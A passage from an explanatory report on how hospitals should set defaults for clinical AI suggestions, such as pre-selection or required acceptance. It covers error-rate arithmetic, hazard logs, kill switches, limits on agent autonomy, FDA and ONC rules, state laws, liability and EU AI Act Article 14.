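Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong suggestions that doctors catch, and *s* is the share of right ones that they spoil. Under discretionary use, the formula applies only to the share of cases in which doctors use the tool (*u*). In the rest they make errors at their unaided rate (*b*):

errors = *N* × {*u* × [*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*] + (1 − *u*) × *b*}

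The table assumes that doctors use an optional tool in 40% of cases. It also shows what would happen if the AI were wrong in 12% of cases, perhaps because it was trained at a hospital with different patients.

| | Wrong suggestions caught | Right suggestions spoiled | Errors if AI is wrong in 4% | Errors if AI is wrong in 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selection | 50% | 2% | 392 | 776 |
| Required acceptance | 70% | 3% | 408 | 624 |
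| Discretionary use | 75% | 3% | about 635 | about 706 |
| AI with nobody checking | 0% | 0% | 400 | 1,200 |
| Doctors without AI | – | – | 800 | 800 |

When 4% of suggestions are wrong, pre-selection gives the fewest errors by a small margin. At 12%, required acceptance is clearly better, because there are three times as many wrong suggestions to catch. Required acceptance catches 20 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions but spoils 1 point more of the right ones. If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the two settings give the same number of errors when 0.20 × *e* = 0.01 × (1 − *e*), so *e* = 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%.

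Under the same assumptions, required acceptance gives the fewest errors until the AI is wrong about 16.5% of the time. Discretionary use then gives the fewest until the AI's error rate reaches about 22.7%, above which the doctors do better without the tool.

A hospital would struggle to tell whether its error rate is above or below 4.8%. If it checked 500 suggestions and found 20 wrong, the measured rate would be 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 6.1%. The catch rates matter just as much. If doctors caught 45% of wrong pre-selected suggestions instead of 50%, pre-selection would produce 412 errors and no longer be the setting with fewer errors. A difference of 16 errors in 10,000 cases is therefore a weak basis for choosing between the settings. The gap between either setting and discretionary use at 4% is more informative, since it would remain even if the assumptions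 changed by a fairly large amount.

The total also depends on how many suggestions spoil because no one answers them. If that share rose from 3% to 10% under required acceptance, the total at a 4% error rate would be 1,080, which is worse than having no AI.

### What the count leaves out

The largest omission from the count is severity. A fatal allergic reaction and a slightly inferior antibiotic each count as one error, which is also why the AI looks about as good with nobody checking it. At a 4% error rate, required acceptance lets through 80 fewer wrong suggestions than pre-selection but spoils 96 more right ones. It therefore does less harm overall if a wrong suggestion that gets through is, on average, more than 1.2 times as harmful as a spoiled right one.

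For the antibiotic tool, that seems likely. A doctor who replaces a good suggestion will usually pick another drug that works reasonably well, whereas a missed allergy can kill. The answer could change if "spoiled" mostly meant that septic patients waited hours for any antibiotic. The team should find out whether this is so before choosing a default.

The formula also holds the catch rate fixed while the AI's error rate changes. If doctors check less carefully as the tool improves, errors may fall less than the formula predicts. For discretionary use, the formula assumes that doctors call up the tool at random. If they use it for their hardest cases, their error rate on the remaining cases will be below 8%, and the AI's error rate on the hard cases may be above 4%.

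Time is also left out. Twenty extra seconds on each of 10,000 drafts a year adds up to about 56 hours, and a prompt can distract from other warnings. An average error rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI is wrong more often. An AI that is wrong in 4% of all cases might be wrong in 15% of those with kidney disease, and the hospital could then use a different setting for these patients.

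On these figures, required acceptance is the better choice for starting an antibiotic, despite its 16 extra errors. Pre-selection has only a tiny advantage, and a wrong drug can cause severe harm that the doctor may not foresee.

### Recording the reason

Someone who was not involved in this choice should be able to understand it from the hazard log and tell when it no longer applies. In England, the manufacturer and the hospital must each keep a hazard log, under rules covered in a later section.

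The usual method comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains that the standard defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Manufacturers can split the likelihood into the probability that a dangerous situation arises and the probability that it then causes harm. With required acceptance, 120 of 10,000 patients get a wrong suggestion that nobody catches, a probability of 1.2%. If one in 50 of those patients came to serious harm (another invented figure), the hospital could expect 2.4 such cases a year, compared with four under pre-selection.

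An entry for the antibiotic tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool suggests a penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it |
| How it could happen | The allergy is only in a scanned letter, and a busy doctor accepts the draft without asking the patient |
| Worst foreseeable harm | Death from an allergic reaction |
| Setting and reason | Required acceptance. Pre-selection gives slightly fewer errors in total but lets 80 more wrong suggestions through |
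| Other controls | The tool suggests no penicillin until the doctor answers a question about allergy |
| New risk from these controls | Delay, if nobody answers the draft. The on-call doctor gets an alert after 30 minutes |
| Risk that remains | The patient is confused and cannot report the allergy |
| Reasons to reopen the decision | A higher AI error rate, frequent delays, or a change in what the tool reads |

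The second row assumes that doctors will sometimes accept drafts without checking them. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers have to consider misuse by professionals as well as lay people when it results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss a predictable careless click as the doctor's fault.

van Vroonhoven also warns against logging only the worst case. Slightly low doses do less harm than a missed allergy, but if they are much more common, they may be the greater risk. They need an entry of their own.

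### Why design ranks above warnings

ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing a risk:

1. Make the design inherently safe, so that the dangerous situation cannot occur.
2. Add protective measures, such as barriers and alarms.
3. Give users information, such as warnings, instructions and training.

A manufacturer should move down the list only when the options above are impossible or not enough. This is because a plug that fits only the right socket works even for a tired or new user, whereas a warning works only if someone reads it, understands it and remembers it at the right moment.

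The weakest control for the penicillin hazard is a sentence in the training slides telling doctors to check for allergies. An alarm that goes off when the record shows an allergy is a protective measure, but it misses allergies recorded only in documents the tool doesn't read. Blocking every penicillin suggestion until the doctor answers the allergy question comes closest to safe design, because she can't get the suggestion by overlooking the question, though she may still answer it wrongly.

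Required acceptance is hard to place on this list. It is a design control in that it reliably prevents the software from placing an order alone, but it stops a wrong suggestion only if the doctor catches the error. If a team's sole control for a severe hazard is "the clinician reviews the output", that control works much like a warning.

The manufacturer also has to verify that each control is in place and effective, and that it creates no new risks. The allergy question creates a new risk if it appears for every patient on every form and doctors learn to click "no".

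ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a technical specification from June 2026, explains how to apply the standard to machine learning. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the specification adds considerations specific to machine learning without changing the process. But it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so the makers of many newer tools still have to work out how the general standard applies.

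### What the specification has to settle

"Required acceptance" is still too vague for a programmer. The specification should begin with the states that an output can be in and say which of them allow anything to happen to the patient:

| State | Meaning | May the pharmacy act? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The draft is waiting and nobody has answered | No |
| Accepted | A named prescriber accepted it as written | Yes |
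| Edited | A named prescriber changed it and accepted the result | Yes |
| Rejected | A prescriber declined it | No |
| Expired | Nobody answered in time, or the patient's data changed | No |
| Withdrawn | The hospital switched the tool off or recalled the output | No |

Without an "expired" state, a draft written on Monday can still be pending on Wednesday, even if the patient's kidneys have failed since then. CDS Hooks, the data standard described earlier, lists decisions based on outdated patient data among its safety risks. HL7 advises the EHR to remove a service's old cards when the same event triggers the service again, but the specification has to set a time limit for cases where the event doesn't recur.

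The specification should then define who may accept an order. A medical student or a nurse without prescribing rights may be able to open the form, and if staff shared a login, the hospital could not tell who had accepted an order.

Small details of the screen can undo the chosen setting. Pressing Enter activates whichever button has "focus". If "Accept" has focus when a draft prescription for penicillin appears, a doctor who is typing a note can accidentally prescribe the drug by pressing Enter to start a new line. Neither the accept button nor the reject button should have focus when the draft appears, and rejecting should take no more clicks than accepting.

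The specification must also define who may change the setting. One reasonable rule is that doctors may choose a more cautious setting for themselves, but only the hospital may choose a less cautious one, after updating the hazard log. A software update should never reset these choices. If an update adds a new kind of action, such as stopping a drug, that action should be off by default. Even if an update to the model leaves every setting intact, it can change the error rate in the calculation that justified them, so that the justification no longer holds.

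The log should contain enough to reconstruct each decision: the suggestion, the data and model version behind it, the setting in force, who responded, when, and what they changed. CDS Hooks provides some of this, including the time of each acceptance or dismissal. But the identifiers that link a report to a suggestion are optional, and without them the EHR doesn't report acceptances. Ignored suggestions also go unreported, so a hospital that wants to count them has to require the EHR to record them.

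### Bulk acceptance

Many order forms have a button that signs everything at once. If that button also signs AI drafts, a doctor can accept an antibiotic that she never looked at, and required acceptance then works like pre-selection.

Under CDS Hooks, a service can specify whether the user may choose only one of the suggestions on a card or any number of them. But one suggestion may contain several actions, and choosing it selects them all. One click on a suggestion called "Treat for pneumonia" could order an antibiotic, fluids and a chest X-ray. A change request that HL7, the standards group, judged persuasive would let the service specify whether a user may pick any of the actions, at most one, or only the full set.

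Banning bulk acceptance altogether would cause a different problem, because some actions belong together. If the tool suggests replacing one antibiotic with another, the doctor has to accept two actions, stopping the old drug and starting the new one. Accepting only the first leaves the patient with no antibiotic, and accepting only the second may leave the patient on two. The antibiotic and the X-ray can be accepted or rejected separately, because each could be right or wrong regardless of the other.

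A sensible rule is to bundle actions only if carrying out some of them without the rest would be unsafe. A hospital might also allow bulk signing for a list of low-risk orders such as routine blood tests.

### Switching the tool off

In *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, Bruce (2026) reports that health IT leaders such as Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health now want a kill switch designed before a tool goes live.

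Switching the tool off stops new suggestions, but the specification also has to say what happens to drafts that are waiting and orders that doctors have already accepted. Waiting drafts should disappear from the form. Accepted orders should normally stand, because cancelling them all could stop treatment for patients who need it, but a pharmacist should get a list of the recent ones to review. The order form has to keep working without the tool, and it should show that the tool is off so that nobody takes a lack of suggestions to mean that the tool found no problems.

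Someone must be able to switch the tool off at any hour. If only the vendor can do so and its support line opens at nine, a hospital that finds a problem at three in the morning will keep receiving suggestions for six hours. When the tool seems unreliable but not dangerous, it is also useful to be able to move it from required acceptance to discretionary use while the hospital investigates.

### Sample requirements

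For the antibiotic tool, the decisions above might become the following requirements. The time limits are examples, and each hospital would have to set its own.

1. **Acceptance.** A suggested antibiotic order must not appear in the pharmacy system or on the nurse's drug chart until a user with prescribing rights accepts it under their own login.
2. **Buttons.** "Accept" and "Reject" must be on the same screen and take one click each. Pressing Enter when the suggestion appears must activate neither.
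3. **Bulk signing.** "Sign all" must leave every antibiotic suggestion in the "proposed" state. If a suggestion replaces one antibiotic with another, both changes must take effect or neither.
4. **Expiry.** A suggestion must expire after 30 minutes without an answer, or at once if the patient's allergies, weight or kidney function change in the record. If it expires and the patient has no active antibiotic order, the on-call doctor must get an alert within one minute.
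5. **Updates.** After a software update, the setting for every existing action must match its value before the update. Any new action must start switched off.
6. **Switching off.** Within five minutes of an authorised user switching the tool off, no form may show a new or waiting suggestion, and every antibiotic form must display "Antibiotic suggestions are off".

A tester can check each of these requirements and get a clear pass or fail, which isn't possible with "The system shall support appropriate clinical oversight." The fourth requirement also shows why the hazard log and the specification should refer to each other. Someone who finds the alert annoying and wants to remove it can then look up which risk it controls.

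### Orders that an agent prepares in several steps

An AI agent can carry out a chain of steps towards a goal. For the man with pneumonia, it might read his notes, extract his allergies, choose an antibiotic, calculate the dose and assemble the orders. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter in a governance handbook, points out that most academic hospitals designed their oversight for AI that advises, not for AI that acts under human supervision without needing approval for each step.

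If each of the plan's five steps is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole plan is right only about 90% of the time. Its error rate of nearly 10% is well above the 4.8% threshold, so the formula favours required acceptance. A team that used the 2% error rate of a single step would choose pre-selection instead.

The doctor may also see only the result of the agent's last step. Richard Zane, a senior physician at a Colorado health system, says that AI can "prebuild orders, but a clinician must click 'accept'", according to Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a repost of an article from Becker's. This rule makes clear who decides, but if the agent misread the allergy list in its second step, the finished order looks normal and requiring a click does little to catch the error.

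One solution is to set limits for each kind of step. ISO's draft machine-learning specification, *Medical devices* (2025), describes autonomy as the ability to generate treatment options, select one and execute it. A hospital could let an agent generate options but not select or execute one. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, suggest setting boundaries by clinical scope, the agent's authority to act and the risk of the decision. In their example, an agent that monitors patients after surgery may retrieve laboratory results by itself but must consult a clinician before changing a dose or ordering a scan. Their article is a viewpoint and does not test the approach.

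They also recommend fixed stop points that the agent cannot pass, whatever it concludes, and a log of its intermediate steps that shows which actions it started and which a clinician approved. Ordering a scan outside the agent's limits counts as a failure even when the patient needed the scan. Hospitals can widen the limits after formal validation.

Reviewing everything in the meantime can take a lot of staff time. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes an AI agent at WellSpan, a health system, that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. A person reviews every interaction before the agent gets more autonomy. If each review took two minutes, the reviews would take about 4,700 hours a month, or roughly 29 full-time jobs. A hospital that plans to review every case should specify how long the review will last and what evidence would end it. Otherwise,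 the review may shrink for lack of staff before anyone has decided that it is safe to stop.

Agents need an additional requirement that single suggestions do not, because an agent can revise its plan after the doctor has approved it, for instance when a new blood result arrives. Her approval should cover only the exact orders she saw. If the agent changes the drug, dose or timing, that order must return to "proposed" and wait for her approval, and any earlier order must stay in force until she answers.

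## What United States rules ask for

No general United States law requires hospitals to have clinicians approve AI outputs in a particular way. Federal device law mainly concerns whether a clinician can check the basis for a recommendation. A federal certification programme covers who can turn on decision support in an EHR, and some states require a licensed person to review particular outputs. If a patient is harmed, a court may also have to decide who is responsible for the setting.

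### How a default can turn software into a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software falls outside the definition only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

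1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

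Software that fails any of the four is a device, and its manufacturer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

The default setting affects whether software meets the third and fourth criteria. An antibiotic tool that shows a doctor three suitable drugs is recommending treatment. If the same model places the order itself, it is no longer making a recommendation, and the doctor has nothing to review before the order takes effect. Changing the default could therefore make the tool a device.

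The FDA explains the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The agency applies the criteria to each software function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. For example, the antibiotic tool might not be regulated as a device when it lists drugs, but might be when it orders a blood test by itself.

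For some products, the default setting doesn't affect whether the software is a device. Software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, so a mammography system is a device even if a radiologist has to approve each finding. The antibiotic tool uses the patient's age, weight, allergies and individual laboratory results, which all count as medical information. It could also use a radiologist's written report, but if it analysed the chest X-ray itself, it would be a device under any setting.

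### Supporting judgement, and the single recommendation

The FDA reads the third criterion as covering software that informs or influences a decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. A list of options qualifies, whether or not the software ranks them. One of the agency's examples is a list, based on clinical guidelines, of test and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms.

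Software that gives one specific treatment output fails this criterion. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements even though the function is still legally a device.

One of the guidance's seven examples of this policy is close to the running example. The guidance describes software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A version that also analyses spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample interacts with light) to diagnose bacterial infections remains under FDA oversight. The example does not mention how the recommendation appears on the screen.

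The pneumonia tool may not meet the condition for enforcement discretion, because several antibiotics are often reasonable for suspected pneumonia. The FDA does not explain in its antibiotic example why only one would be appropriate. A manufacturer could still rely on that example, or it could avoid the question by listing the suitable drugs. Listing them would fit the trial evidence that physicians were more willing to depart from an existing plan when shown several alternatives.

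Three of the seven examples describe an output that should be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a professional. These outputs are a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, a summary of a radiologist's findings and a list of possible diagnoses. Two more mention review in other words. The remaining two, including the antibiotic example, describe only a recommendation for the professional "to consider".

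"Reviewed, revised, and finalized" sounds much like required acceptance, since somebody has to finish the draft before anyone uses it. The phrase fits pre-selection less well. A manufacturer could argue that a doctor finalizes an order when she signs the form, but her signature doesn't show that she reviewed the pre-filled line.

### Reviewing the basis for a recommendation

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain:

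- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which data it needs and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language
- what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including missing data

The last item applies directly to the man with the penicillin allergy. The on-screen note suggested earlier, that the tool had not searched scanned letters, would provide this information. In one of the FDA's non-device examples, software for end-stage kidney disease likewise shows whether the record was missing any expected information.

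An accept button does not keep software from being a device if doctors can't see the basis for its recommendations. The guidance describes software that gives doctors a ranked list of depression treatments. The decision isn't urgent, the doctor has several options, and the software identifies the patient information it used. It is still a device because it does not provide the full clinical studies or show which ones best match the patient.

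Another example is a tool that uses the written findings from a mammogram to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but doctors can't see which patient information it considered or what most influenced its suggestions. It too is a device, and requiring a doctor's approval for each suggestion would not change that.

The fourth criterion concerns whether a doctor *can* review the basis for a recommendation, but a doctor who can may not do so. In the dermatology study described earlier, showing sources on the screen seemed to make wrong answers more persuasive. The FDA advises putting the most relevant information first to avoid overload, and says some developers may need usability testing to show their design works.

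### Urgent decisions

In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis. The agency does not give a general cut-off in minutes or hours, but its examples help to locate one:

| Not urgent: enforcement discretion may apply | Urgent: remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event | Predicting that risk for the next 24 hours |
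| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

The guidance also classifies a sepsis alarm as a device function. A manufacturer that offers the antibiotic tool for stable patients with pneumonia therefore has a better case for non-device status than one that offers it for patients with septic shock. Requiring the doctor to click "Accept" does not give her more time. A hospital that asks how much time the clinician has when it chooses a default is also collecting facts that matter to the tool's legal status.

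### What changed from 2022, and whether automation still counts

The previous final guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about single outputs. Under it, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. The FDA also warned that automation bias was more likely when software gave one answer instead of a list. The 2026 guidance introduces enforcement discretion for single recommendations and leaves out that warning.

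The FDA's current guidance states that the agency considers both the "level of software automation" and the urgency of the decision when judging whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Law firms have disagreed about whether the level of automation still matters because the FDA moved both factors from the third criterion, where the 2022 text discussed them, to the end of its discussion of the fourth. The guidance then describes automation bias, including errors of commission and omission.

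In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation from March, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list the same two factors and explain that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth. The correction of 29 January removed leftover references to urgency from the discussion of the third criterion. Some of the guidance's examples still cite both criteria for urgent software, which could easily confuse someone who reads only the examples.

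The FDA does not define levels of automation or explain how much they matter, and it does not discuss pre-ticked boxes or cancellation windows. The table below is therefore an inference from the guidance, based on the assumption that the antibiotic tool is for non-urgent cases and shows the doctor the basis for its suggestions.

| Setting | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary use, with a list of drugs | Probably not a device | The doctor chooses among recommendations |
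| Required acceptance, with one drug | Enforcement discretion, if only one drug is appropriate | The doctor can review the draft before it takes effect |
| Pre-selection | Uncertain | The doctor can review the order but may sign without noticing it |
| Act unless stopped | Probably a device | The software acts before the doctor has reviewed anything |

A change of audience can matter as much as a change of setting. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA doesn't enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. If a hospital stops requiring clinicians to review the replies a tool drafts to patients, a reply that recommends a treatment will go straight to the patient, and the exclusion for professionals' software may no longer apply.

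Because these criteria concern the software's intended purpose, a manufacturer should decide which settings it supports and lock the rest. If one company supplies the AI and another the EHR, they should agree in writing on which settings the product allows.

### Guidance is not law

The four criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them does not bind the agency or anyone else. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something. A manufacturer may take another approach if that approach satisfies the statute.

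This flexibility is a risk for manufacturers that rely on enforcement discretion, because the agency could change its policy while the function remains legally a device. The statute also lets the health secretary, after giving notice and allowing time for comment, bring an excluded function back under device rules if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework.

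The guidance calls for recommendations that a professional can review, but not for an accept button, a pop-up or a typed reason. A vendor that claims "the FDA requires this pop-up" should therefore be able to cite a more specific requirement, such as a condition of its own product's clearance.

### What a certified EHR has to offer

The health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, certifies EHR products under a second set of federal rules. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but most large ones seek it because hospitals and clinicians need certified products to avoid some reductions in Medicare payments.

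One certification criterion, at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers "decision support interventions". ASTP/ONC adopted it in a rule published in January 2024, and it replaced an older criterion for clinical decision support at the start of 2025. The new criterion distinguishes evidence-based interventions, such as a rule taken from a guideline, from predictive ones, which use models trained on data. As adopted, it has three parts that relate to defaults.

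**Activation.** The EHR must let a limited set of identified users activate interventions and configure them by role. A hospital can therefore name in its hazard log the people who decide whether to switch on an antibiotic tool. The requirement doesn't specify whether the tool's suggestions appear already ticked or need to be accepted first.

An EHR must let users give feedback on evidence-based interventions and must be able to export that feedback along with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement doesn't cover predictive interventions, so a hospital that wants the same record for its AI suggestions has to require it in the contract or specification.

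For predictive interventions, the criterion lists 31 "source attributes", including the intended patients, the data used to develop the model, known risks and test results. One attribute is the model's intended role in decisions, such as whether it informs, augments or replaces clinical management. A hospital can compare this role with its planned default. If the developer designed a model to inform doctors and the hospital plans to let it place orders, the hospital needs new evidence that this is safe.

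The EHR developer must provide this information for models it supplies. For a third party's model, the EHR must have a place to record the information, but the hospital may have to obtain it.

The information can also help hospitals comply with a federal anti-discrimination rule. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, the rule requires "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. If a hospital learns that a model performs worse for one group of patients, it could choose a more cautious setting for that group.

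In December 2025, ASTP/ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove or revise more than half of its certification criteria. It would cut the source-information requirements, often called "model cards", from the decision support criterion. The comment period closed on 27 February 2026. The requirements will change only if the agency publishes a final rule, so buyers should check the current regulation before relying on them.

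Without the model cards, developers would still have some reasons to provide the information. A developer that wants its software to stay outside the device definition would still need to show doctors the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA recommends much of the same content. For software that is already a device, or information the developer would rather not disclose, a hospital would depend more on its contract.

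### State laws that reward or require human review

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law does not cover messages about appointments, billing or other administrative matters.

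A California hospital can therefore set its software to send AI replies automatically, in which case it must label them, or to hold each reply until a clinician has reviewed it, in which case it can omit the label. Unread drafts would not qualify for this exemption, whether the software sends them after an hour without a clinician's response or a clinician releases 20 at once with a "send all" button.

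California goes further for health insurers and requires a human decision. Under Senate Bill 1120, also in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

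The prohibition does not cover approvals, so an insurer can let software approve a scan immediately and send every possible refusal to a physician. The default then depends on whether the software would approve or refuse. Hospitals could apply the same idea to their own tools. For example, software might add a missing safety test automatically but wait for a doctor before cancelling one.

Texas puts a duty on the individual practitioner. Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. They must act within the scope of their licence, review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards, and tell patients that they use AI.

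A hospital's default can make the review duty easy or hard to meet. If an AI scribe files its notes automatically, the doctor may have unreviewed records in her name because of a setting she didn't choose. The section doesn't require her to review the record before it takes effect, so a hospital could comply with a later review. Holding the note as a draft is safer, since another clinician might act on an incorrect allergy entry before the doctor reviews the note. It is less clear whether a suggested prescription counts as a "record" before anyone signs it.

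Several more state requirements took effect in 2026:

- **Texas** (January): House Bill 149 requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI to patients no later than the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Human review does not remove this duty.
- **Nebraska** (January): Under Legislative Bill 77, an AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.
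- **Arizona** (July): Under House Bill 2175, an insurer's medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

In Nebraska, an insurer could argue that a physician who glanced at an AI-drafted denial gave it a basis other than AI. Arizona's wording is harder to satisfy with a glance because it describes the judgement the director must exercise. Neither law specifies a minimum review time or a way to prove that the review was genuine. Utah, by contrast, has moved towards more automation by letting an AI system renew prescriptions.

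### Who answers for a weak default

None of these rules fully determines who pays when a patient is harmed. That usually depends on state negligence and product liability law, and on the hospital's contracts with its vendors.

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for dividing responsibility when clinical AI harms patients. It gives distinct duties to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when they have little say in how others develop and deploy it. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover another's legal costs, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable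 when clinical AI harms patients*.

Yesil (2026) writes in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, an article on a health AI company's blog, that the AMA's position is that human oversight cannot make up for inadequate system design. This matches the ranking of controls in ISO 14971.

In November, the AMA then called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim and Owens report that its policy would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible if they require the use of a particular AI product and it causes a harmful error. The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from this policy, and courts do not have to follow it.

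The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, put more of the responsibility on the doctor in its 2024 guidance. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that this emphasis surprised him, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

Courts have not settled whether AI developers are liable for what their tools do. Bettelheim and Owens describe a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But they also quote Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who sees courts around the country concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

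Suppose a hospital switches the antibiotic tool from required acceptance to pre-selection to save time, and a busy doctor signs for the penicillin without noticing it. Under the AMA's approach, the doctor would be responsible for her clinical judgement, the developer for the model and for what the developer disclosed about the model's limits, and the hospital for how it deployed the tool. Her signature would be a weak defence for the hospital if she could not change the setting and nothing on the form showed that software had filled in the line.

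Her lawyer would probably ask why the hospital made the change. In the invented example earlier, pre-selection let more wrong suggestions through than required acceptance did. A hospital that recorded this and explained why it accepted the risk at least has a reason to defend. Without an entry in the hazard log, it may struggle to show that anyone considered the danger.

The hospital also needs to know who did what. Yesil warns that AI tools often read the EHR through shared service accounts, which hide the individual user. If the log shows only that "AI service" opened the chart and an order followed, the hospital may be unable to tell whether the doctor accepted a suggestion, changed it or never saw it.

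Making the tool optional could reduce the hospital's exposure under the AMA's November policy, which concerns products an organisation requires its staff to use. But a hospital that calls a tool optional while pre-ticking its suggestions on every admission form would struggle to argue that doctors chose to use it.

The hospital should check the vendor's contract before anyone changes the default. If the contract ends the vendor's responsibility once "a clinician accepts the output", the hospital should find out whether signing a form with a pre-selected order counts as acceptance. If it does, the hospital could lose its claim against the vendor when a doctor signs without noticing the order.

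## What European Union and United Kingdom rules ask for

European Union law comes closer than American law to regulating the default itself. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" systems, which include much clinical software, so that people can effectively oversee them. This duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and the European Commission has proposed exempting such devices from most of the Act. England already requires manufacturers and hospitals to record the hazards of clinical software, including those of its defaults, but lets them choose the default settings.

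### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do certain things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The legal text, available on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, does not mention defaults. The second and third columns below show one way to translate it into design.

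| The person must be able to | What the default needs | For the antibiotic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it | The screen separates "checked, no problem" from "not checked" | The form states that the tool has not searched scanned letters |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Entries made by software look different from the clinician's own | A label marks the suggested drug as AI output |
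| Interpret the output correctly | The facts behind the output appear beside it | Kidney function appears next to the dose |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output | Refusing is as easy as accepting, and the form works without the tool | One click rejects the drug and leaves an empty field |
| Override or reverse the output | There is still time to undo the action | The doctor can cancel before the nurse gives the dose |
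| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar | Stopping leaves the patient safe | If the tool was replacing one antibiotic with another, the old one continues |

The duty on automation bias is unusual because few laws name a psychological tendency. It applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, as most CDS does. But the law requires only that the clinician can stay aware of the bias, and awareness seems to offer little protection. In the experiments described earlier, wrong advice misled even physicians with AI training and students who knew that some alerts were wrong. A paragraph about automation bias in the user manual might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 14 without making patients much safer.

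In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this part of the law divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between manufacturers and deployers, and that its focus on manufacturers neglects the conditions in which people use the software. They also question whether the Act should regulate the risk of this bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

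Pre-selection fits this duty badly, because a manufacturer that ships the penicillin line already ticked has to help the doctor resist a tendency that its own form encourages. Labelling the line as AI output would help show that the manufacturer took the duty seriously, but evidence from tests with wrong suggestions would be more convincing.

### Does every output need acceptance first?

Article 14 requires that a clinician be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. It does not require her to accept each output before it takes effect. If it did, she would have little to reverse.

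The article's final paragraph, which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, supports the same reading. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. The lawmakers therefore knew how to require confirmation before anyone acts, and they did not require it for clinical software.

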